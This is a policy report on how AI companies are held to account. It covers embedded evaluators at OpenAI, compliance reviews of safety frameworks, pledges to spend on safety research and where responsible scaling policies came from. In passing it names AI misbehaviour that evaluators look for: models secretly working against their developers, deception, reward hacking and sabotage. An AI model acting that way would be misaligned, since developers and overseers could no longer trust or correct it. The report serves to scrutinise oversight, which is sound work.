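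Apollo Research published the most detailed terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, they will do about 500 days of work in total, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, as well as training data, records of how it intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged.

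OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could cover a great deal, since a company may regard almost any detail of its training methods as a trade secret.

Apollo will publish two reports. Under the rules Zvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those METR had in June for GPT-5.6 Sol.

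Apollo has less freedom to publish what it learns from conversations. An engineer might mention, for example, that one of the monitors was off for a week in May. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn what was left out.

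METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from that run, along with records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but not yet on its scope.

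Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests, since a good score on a bad test means little. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well the company's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). OpenAI will supply the evaluations, their results, selected models and documents from its safety cases. The public knows least about the models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Zvi reports that Transluce can't publish results about them.

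Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own software to monitor OpenAI's training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. This looks like the closest thing yet to the white-box access that the scientists wanted for auditors. But the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Zvi compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

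The table sets the four agreements beside OpenAI's promise and the scientists' standard.

| | Subject | Time and staff | Access | Contact with employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September promise | AI systems and developers' practices | Continuing, as Balesni understood it | "Employee-like" | Implied by employee-like access | No detailed terms |
| Scientists' standard | The model; at Venice, also the company | On site from the start of development | White-box, with fine-tuning; systems and records | "Sufficient" to verify claims | No detailed terms |
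| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against developers | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Approved staff; others through OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can discuss |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Not announced | Checkpoints and records from that run | Not specified | Terms not announced |
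| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; number of staff not announced | Selected models, tests, results, safety-case documents | Approved researchers | Public findings, except on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Not announced | "Deep access" to models and systems | Not specified | Mainly for OpenAI; some findings public |

### Is this employee-like access?

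Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's new safety program plainly wasn't enough. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

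Under Apollo's rules, if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. The employee therefore can't discuss a problem with the evaluator in confidence. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". Evaluators who can talk only to people the company has chosen may never learn which records to ask for.

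Mother Jones (whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI) objected that OpenAI also approves individual members of some evaluation teams and gives each organisation different terms. All three dismissed researchers saw the November programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni said outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why access needed negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer.

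OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurances, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The point about standards is partly right, because the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions and GovAI's design were only two months old and the industry had not agreed to either. But OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to know what its own employees can see. Some employees may have no access to training data or unreleased models, so Apollo's team may see more than they do in that respect. However, ordinary employees can talk to their colleagues without asking permission.

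Security is a better reason for caution. Companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to a rival, according to CNA. Evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify keeping devices on site and setting some limits on who sees the most valuable code, but they don't explain why an evaluator already inside the building should need OpenAI's involvement to hear an employee's concerns.

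The agreements are still a large step beyond earlier practice. SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra in September, while Apollo's team has four months and can study how OpenAI trained its models. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's scope extremely narrow, but considered the four collaborations reasonable in themselves and a good start if broader ones follow.

The evaluators' role falls short of what the scientists wanted. Apollo and METR can look back at how a model developed, but neither appears to have a continuing role from the start of each new model's development, and it is unclear whether any of the four evaluators is allowed to fine-tune a model. Zvi says that none of the assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

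It is too early to know how OpenAI will use its right to redact. If Apollo's team started work when the company announced the agreement, the four months will end in March 2027.

### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic made its promise first, but does not appear to have published comparable terms by late November. Most of what is public continues earlier work. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. In October it reviewed the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and in November it reviewed the section on automated research. These reviews can be probing, as METR's dispute with Anthropic over the pace of research showed. But a reviewer who starts from a company's report mainly tests the claims the company chose to make, while an embedded evaluator can look for problems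 that nobody at the company has written about.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also welcomed posts by leaders of other companies as calls for embedded evaluation, including Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. It cites none from Meta. Google and Meta had taken part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a pilot risk assessment that METR ran in February and March. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has since agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, or on what terms.

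### Who pays the evaluators?

An evaluator that depends on a company's money has a reason to please it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and it can afford to work this way. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. OpenAI's protocols for the November agreements also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

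Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Zvi relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire also helps OpenAI debug its models. With both ties, it would struggle to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition. That matters less if readers treat Goodfire as a technical partner, but OpenAI lists it alongside the others as an independent assessor.

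Even a well-funded evaluator needs access that only the company can give. METR acknowledged the effect of this dependence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the result of a pilot with four companies. It wrote that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety, although these are among the things the public would most like to know. According to a reader's comment summarising a footnote in the report, companies could leave the exercise silently at any time, METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and it held back unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future.

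OpenAI's evaluators face the same pressure. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. OpenAI will probably have seen Transluce's conclusions from the first assessment by the time the second is due to start.

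## Who checks that a company follows its own policy?

None of the four evaluators that OpenAI admitted in November appears to be responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety framework. Testing a model doesn't show this either, because the model can pass every test even if its developer skips the reviews it promised. Keeping those promises also doesn't guarantee that the model is safe to release.

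In a compliance review, an outside body compares what a company did with what its framework says. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest plan for one. The paper distinguishes a compliance review from an adequacy review, which judges whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough to control the risk. The scientists' phrase "independently scrutinized" could cover both kinds of review.

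### How a review would work

Anthropic's exchanges with contractors lacked biological-weapons filters for eleven months, and the company did not spot the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is. This makes it a useful case for testing whether a reviewer who arrived halfway through would have found the gap.

The reviewer would first list the promises to check and decide what each one covers. For example, a promise to run filters might apply to contractors as well as customers, or only to customers. If the policy is unclear, the reviewer would have to get an answer before looking at any evidence.

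The next step is to turn each promise into something a person can check. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The reviewer can grade the promise as written, which takes little work but leaves much to interpretation. The company can break the promise down into controls, specific measures that are either in place or not. For the filters, one control might require written approval for every exception, and another might require a weekly automatic test that sends a forbidden question through every route into the model. The third way is to grade how mature a process is on a five-level scale, from improvised to excellent, but companies rarely use such scales to check compliance.

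Then the reviewer gathers evidence, and the choice of evidence largely determines what the review can find:

- Organisation charts and board minutes would show that someone was in charge of the filters.
- Internal procedures would show how staff were supposed to approve exceptions.
- Interviews might turn up an engineer who knew that the contractors' system worked differently.
- System logs would show whether the filters ran.

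A reviewer with only the first two kinds of evidence would probably have passed Anthropic. Even a small sample of the logs could have revealed the missing filter. If 1% of all conversations had no filter, a random sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. But the sample would have to include the contractors' conversations, and a company that has overlooked a system may forget to give the reviewer that system's logs.

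Documents are a poor substitute for talking to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would make good reviews expensive and reviewers hard to find.

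No existing type of firm has all the skills. The four big accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research know the models but, when Homewood and colleagues wrote, had never done a compliance review. The paper therefore suggests hiring an accounting firm with an evaluation firm as its subcontractor. (METR is among the authors' affiliations, so the paper is partly recommending its authors' own colleagues.)

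The table compares the lightest and the most thorough reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose with the review Anthropic promises in version 3.4 of its policy.

| | Lightest version | Most thorough version | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big accounting firm | Big accounting firm with specialists | "Third-party"; no type named |
| Evidence | Charts, minutes, public statements | Also procedures, interviews, logs and models | Not specified |
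| Standard | Framework as written | Detailed list of controls | "Main procedural commitments" |
| Publication | That a review took place | Summary; details go privately to governments and others | No promise to publish |
| If the company fails | No delay | Delay some work until key failings are fixed | No delay promised |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | About once a year |

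### What a review is worth, and what it costs

Homewood and colleagues expect companies to comply better when they know a review is coming, because studies in other fields have found that employees do better work when they expect an audit. Staff also sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A review gives the board a view of the company that doesn't come from the people the board oversees.

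Rivals may benefit too. A company that can see that its rivals keep their promises has less reason to weaken its own.

Outside reviews carry a security risk because reviewers see company secrets. One study that the paper cites counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies already accept this risk when outsiders check their security. Anthropic holds an outside certificate for its information security, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. Reviews also take up managers' and lawyers' time, and because part of that work is the same for a company of any size, the burden is greatest for small ones.

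A review can also be wrong. A reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to pass the client, and a false pass may be worse than no review because it makes everyone less careful. Staff may keep quiet about a danger for fear of retaliation, or because a written record that the company knew of it could be used against the company in court.

The timing of a review also matters. A company that picks its own date can wait until its compliance looks good. With a fixed yearly date, it may be unusually careful for only a few weeks. Homewood and colleagues point out that tying the review to a model's release would encourage that care when it is most useful, but could delay the release, so companies are likely to resist it.

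### Who has promised one, and who has had one?

By May 2025, two companies, Anthropic and G42, had committed to outside compliance reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues. Neither appears to have published one since. On a yearly schedule, Anthropic should have commissioned at least one by now. Its policy doesn't require it to publish the result or announce that a review took place, so it may have commissioned one without disclosing it, which would give the public no assurance.

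Anthropic also limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the company published a Risk Report on time without considering whether the report was any good.

The closest thing to a published compliance review is Anthropic's October 2024 review of itself. Anthropic listed four lapses, including the late tests and the missing safety buffer. Another was that it had replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better and judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, but it concluded that it needed to track its compliance more carefully. The list is candid, but readers have only the company's word that it is complete.

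Many companies don't promise even an internal check. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks 0% for internal audit. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role. Some companies may have auditors they don't mention. If a company has no internal audit, an outside review will take longer and cost more, because nobody has found the obvious problems first.

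Under Anthropic's current policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets an update on these reports every quarter. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, so many people could notice a false statement. If Anthropic confirms a breach that creates a serious safety risk, it must tell the board but can choose whether to tell the public.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

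Anthropic has separate rules for outside review of its Risk Reports. It says it will "work toward" having all of them reviewed in public, but it requires a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review, which may be private.

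Anthropic seems to have invited the earlier reviews voluntarily, because the first condition for a compulsory review was not met until this autumn. The company declared the threshold met on 10 November, so a heavily redacted report on such models should now trigger a compulsory review.

The reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers can have no family or romantic ties to anyone there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see nearly everything, assess whether the redactions are justified, and can publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct if they leave out confidential details.

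METR has done most of these reviews. It reviewed the pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in October 2025 and the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It then reviewed the first Risk Report in May and two sections of the second in October and November.

The May review is the most critical of the first three. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used the model, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. But it accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested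 so and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

METR published two versions of this review. One assessed the report as METR first received it, and the other took into account changes Anthropic was planning, so Anthropic was willing to correct its text.

Other groups have begun similar work. MCNAIR examined Anthropic's judgement of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could substitute for expert researchers in chemical and biological weapons. It urged the company to develop new tests with third parties and to allow independent risk assessments. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for this danger was from May 2026.

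All of these are adequacy reviews, which assess whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound. For the most part, they don't check whether the company did what it promised. A reviewer could find the argument about biological weapons convincing without learning that the filters were off.

The outside reviews also come late. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make their decision first, and the outside reviewer gets the report up to a week after the board does. Anthropic then asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. METR's reviews of the two Risk Reports took longer than that to appear, though METR may not have been late, because the 30 days run from when the reviewer receives the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the outside review finished before the board sees a report, which would be an improvement because the board could then act on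 the review.

### A vague promise cannot be audited

Anyone can easily check some of Anthropic's promises. For example, Anthropic must publish each Risk Report within 30 days of the date it covers. The August report covered models up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, exactly 30 days later, so Anthropic met the limit.

Other promises are too vague for a reviewer to judge. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and almost any amount of work would satisfy that. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review of such promises can become a box-ticking exercise. They suggest that companies turn optional clauses into if-then commitments, and that reviewers name every promise they found too vague to judge. The second idea would take little work. A reviewer who checked OpenAI's framework for vague promises before February 2026 might have spotted the ambiguity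 behind the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Here is how one sentence could be fixed. On drafts of its Risk Reports, Anthropic writes: "We will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties with relevant expertise." A company could send one email to a friendly professor, get no reply and still have kept this promise. An auditable version might read:

> Before the chief executive approves a Risk Report, at least two outside experts on each threat, with no financial interest in Anthropic, will have ten working days to read the full section on that threat and comment in writing. The Responsible Scaling Officer will answer every comment in writing. If Anthropic skips this step for any section, it will say so and explain why in the published report.

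| Current wording | Problem for a reviewer | Evidence under the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| "usually" | No way to say how many omissions are too many | Every report has comments or a published reason for their absence |
| "seek feedback" | An unanswered request counts | Dated comments and replies |
| "trusted" | Could mean an investor | Signed declarations of financial interests |
| "relevant expertise" | Could be expertise in anything related to AI | Experts matched to each threat |

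The new version still lets Anthropic skip the step in an emergency, but the company must disclose that it did so. It doesn't require the company to follow the experts' advice, and no procedural rule could guarantee that.

The usual objection to precise promises is that they go out of date. Anthropic concluded from its 2024 self-review that its policy needed more flexibility, and Zvi calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the 2026 version. That is a fair reason not to fix the tests in advance, but a weaker reason to leave procedures vague. A company can choose its tests later and still promise to publish which ones it chose, when it chose them and who approved them.

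### From invited reviews to required audits

California's SB-53 may make companies more reluctant to write clear policies, because it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company's lawyers would probably advise it to write "may" wherever it can. Penalties for breaking commitments work best when a rule also sets how specific those commitments must be.

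Illinois is expected to require annual audits from 2028, California is expected to keep a register of auditors, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are said to be planning a standards body for 2027. A legal requirement would mean companies could no longer choose whether to be audited. A register could help companies and the public find auditors, but its value would depend on what auditors have to prove to be listed.

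The standards body could matter most because, as Krywko reports, no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. It could decide what evidence an auditor must see and how to grade an unclear promise. But three of the companies that need auditing would help write its rules, so the rules would deserve more trust if people from outside the industry had a real say in them.

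## Did companies put a third of their AI research spending into safety?

Bengio and colleagues asked major tech companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into a list of research problems and into "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". No frontier developer appears to have accepted this target. A numerical target should be easier to audit than a promise of "significant effort", but no frontier developer seems to publish the figures needed to check how close it comes.

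The scientists recommended such a large share because they thought companies could not solve safety problems the way they improve capabilities. A company can often get a more capable model by training a bigger one with more computing power. The scientists argued that this would not fix models that exploit weak oversight or behave unpredictably in new situations, and that these problems were unlikely to disappear as models improved. They thought people would have to work on these problems directly, and that more research might make progress because so few had tried.

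The scientists admitted that they did not know whether the research could succeed in time, and they gave no calculation for the one-third figure. A company that spent 30% on safety would have missed the target but still accepted most of their argument.

### What counts as safety research?

Companies don't publish how they divide their AI research budgets, and even someone who saw the accounts would have to decide which work counts as safety. For example, one common technique trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists this technique among the ways to align AI, but it also makes a chatbot more useful and easier to sell. The scientists' own list of safety research is also broad, and includes reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and building defences against AI-enabled attacks.

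The unit of measurement also matters, because some safety research needs skilled people more than computing power. For example, a developer might spend $3 billion a year on AI research, with $2 billion going to computing and $1 billion to 1,000 researchers paid $1 million each.

| | Researchers | Computing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 650 | $1,750 million | $2,400 million |
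| Safety research | 250 | $50 million | $300 million |
| Work that serves both | 100 | $200 million | $300 million |
| **Safety share without the mixed work** | 25% | 2.5% | 10% |
| **Safety share with the mixed work** | 35% | 12.5% | 20% |

This company could accurately announce that more than a third of its researchers work on safety, even though safety gets only 2.5% of the computing power. The last column is the relevant one because the scientists asked for a share of the budget. By that measure, the company misses the target even if it counts all the mixed work.

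### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI has come closest to what the scientists requested, with a promise it made on 5 July 2023, three months before they first published the request. It announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

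OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company acquired more chips. If it had 100,000 chips then and a million by 2027, the pledge would still cover only 20,000, or 2% of the total.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said anonymously that it never got close to 20%. The team's computing power came from the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the computing power in the fourth year.

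The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the same source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Most of the sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, who then returned. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25, reassigning its members. Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike's statement supports the anonymous accounts, so the team was almost certainly short of computing power. Whether OpenAI broke its pledge is less clear, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company never set a yearly minimum.

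Five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge, and what steps it was taking, in a letter of 22 July 2024 that the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) published. If OpenAI did not plan to honour it, they asked what percentage of its computing power went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would keep the promise over multiple years and that the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day Altman restated the pledge in a post that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces, writing that OpenAI would allocate at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company".

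Altman's version sounds bigger than the original because it doesn't mention that the pledge covered only computing power secured by July 2023. But it is also easier to meet, because "safety efforts" could include work on current models as well as on superintelligence. The 2023 announcement reserved the computing power for aligning superintelligence and described work on the safety of current models as additional. In the example with 20,000 chips, OpenAI might now count chips that run filters for ChatGPT. The announcement did say that many teams would contribute, so OpenAI had some basis for denying that all the computing power was for Superalignment. The company does not appear to have published how much computing power it has used towards the pledge.

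### What companies and outsiders have reported since

Anthropic has published the clearest figure for safety's share of a company's research. In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed computing allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

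Anthropic called these estimates conservative because it classed work as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. Both points are fair, so Anthropic may well spend more than 6% of its research budget on safety. But safety's share of computing would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third, and the estimates cover a single week, which may not be typical. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures, which would make the figures more reliable.

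Estimates of staff numbers are even rougher. In March 2026 Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that the leading labs had declined to give her staff figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of her column, gives a total of 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so about 3% worked full-time on safety.

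That percentage compares safety staff with all employees, including those who do no research, so it can't be compared directly with the scientists' target. Glass.ai probably also missed some safety staff, although it counted even temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but again declined to provide their own. Anthropic, for which Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff, said that safety was embedded across its key teams and "not siloed into one function". This may be true, but it would also make the company's safety spending harder for anyone to measure.

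Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by 30 November Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was transferring more than 100 others. It had also postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January. If Glass.ai's earlier count was roughly right, these transfers could double the number of safety staff it found at Anthropic. However, some of the work is fixing flaws in the company's own systems, which is valuable but isn't among the research problems the scientists listed.

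Publications are a poor guide to spending. In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke used a Gemini model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers from their titles. The share about safety had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. But readers pointed out that the analysis seemed to miss many safety posts on a separate Anthropic site, and that companies rarely publish research that would help rivals build more capable models. Safety may therefore make up a much larger share of a company's publications on frontier models than of its work on them.

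Another 20% figure is easy to confuse with OpenAI's pledge. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses computing equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" (inference means running a model). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing is monitored. If a company monitors 30 of every 100 units of computing, the monitors use about six more. Those six units run a safeguard, whereas the scientists wanted companies to fund research into unsolved problems. That research might include inventing a better monitor, but would not normally include running one.

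### Why did companies adopt if-then commitments but not this target?

Cost is probably the main reason. An if-then commitment may cost a company little until a model approaches a threshold, while a spending target costs money from the first year, regardless of test results. A company that meets the target alone also gives its rivals an advantage.

Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing power for capability research, 6% for safety research and 34% for customers. To give safety a third of its research computing, it could move 16 percentage points from capability research to safety, which would slow the development of new models. Or it could keep capability research at 60% and take 24 points from customers, which would leave only 10% for the service that brings in revenue.

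Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, mathematically models whether a company should take computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research, unlike taking it from customers, delays new capabilities. The delay gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. The better source depends on how much customers gain once the company finishes developing the most advanced models. If they gain a great deal, they lose a lot from a delay, so it is better to take the computing power from customers.

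In Gan's main example, funding extra safety research this way, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has been able to measure. They don't show that one-third is the right share, but they suggest that a modest sacrifice by customers could be worthwhile if safety research is as productive as the model assumes.

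A company could also object that the target rewards spending instead of results. If its researchers found a cheap way to make models honest, its safety share might fall even though its models had become safer. It could raise the share by relabelling existing work as safety research. Both are weaknesses of the target, but they don't explain why OpenAI refused a team's request for computing power when the team had ideas for using it. A company worried about a misleading target could publish its spending without accepting the target, as Anthropic has begun to do for computing.

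Companies making if-then commitments had a template from METR and, after the Seoul summit, a deadline. Anyone could see whether a company had published a framework. The request to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety came with no agreed definition of safety research and no standard way to report the spending. Rivals could also learn from a detailed budget what a company was working on.

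Computing power may be easier to report than money. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record how many hours its chips spend on each task, adjust for the type of chip, classify the tasks and publish the totals. They warn that a basic version would leave too many loopholes to verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to confirm a large shift, such as the fall in capability research from 66% to 20% of computing in their example, but too coarse to show whether a company had raised its safety share by a few points.

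Their method mainly separates capability work from everything else, including serving customers, so checking the scientists' target would also require a separate category for safety research. Some proposals now call for such a category. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for "transparent safety research".

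## Would responsible scaling policies have appeared without the scientists?

The scientists' paper asked for if-then commitments and for a third of AI research spending to go to safety and ethical use, but companies adopted only the commitments. They may therefore have had other reasons for making them. Anthropic also published the first responsible scaling policy five weeks before the paper went online, which raises further doubt that the paper prompted these policies.

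### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter |
| 24 May 2023 | Researchers from companies, universities and non-profits post "Model evaluation for extreme risks" |
| 30 May 2023 | Hundreds of scientists and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by seven companies |
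| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its proposal for such policies |
| Late October 2023 | The scientists' paper goes online; OpenAI publishes a safety update for the British summit |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
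| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, but the idea came from outside the company. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the Alignment Research Center, which then included ARC Evals (now METR). In its first policy, Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". ARC Evals published that framework a week later, crediting Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design" and thanking Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

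The British government also played a part. Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it asked frontier developers to outline their policies on "responsible capability scaling", according to *From Principles to Rules* (2024). The same paper traces this type of policy to METR, "especially Paul Christiano".

### Four explanations

There are four possible explanations, and we would expect different evidence for each. The scientists' statements could have caused the policies, or they could have echoed what companies were already doing. The statements and the policies could both have come from the same circle of people. Or someone else could have invented the policies, and the statements could have helped them spread.

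| Explanation | Dates | Acknowledgements | Wording | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Statements come first, with time to draft a policy | Companies cite the statements | Companies adopt demands that only the scientists made | Signatories advise companies, or staff recall being persuaded |
| **Echo** | Policies or proposals come first | Scientists cite them | The scientists' request follows their structure | Scientists learn of the idea from outside |
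| **Common source** | Both appear close together, in either order | Both cite the same earlier work | Similar ideas, perhaps under different names | The same people or their colleagues work on both |
| **Spread** | Most policies follow the statements | Later policies, or the governments that requested them, cite the scientists | The scientists' phrases turn up in later documents | Signatories advise governments or join companies |

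More than one of these can be true, and the answer can differ from one policy to the next.

### Anthropic's first policy

The October paper can't have caused a policy that Anthropic published in September, unless the scientists had already influenced the company privately. No public document suggests that they had.

The earlier statements may have contributed to the policies. ARC Evals wrote that it intended responsible scaling policies to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. The pause letter had made the moratorium a public issue six months earlier, so it probably affected how ARC Evals presented the idea. But the letter's organisers did not welcome the result. *Taking control* (2023), a critique of responsible scaling policies, quotes Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, comparing the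 term "responsible scaling" to "clean coal". If the letter contributed to Anthropic's policy, it probably did so by making a milder alternative more attractive.

The extinction statement is weak evidence that scientists persuaded companies, because the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. It also recommended no particular policy.

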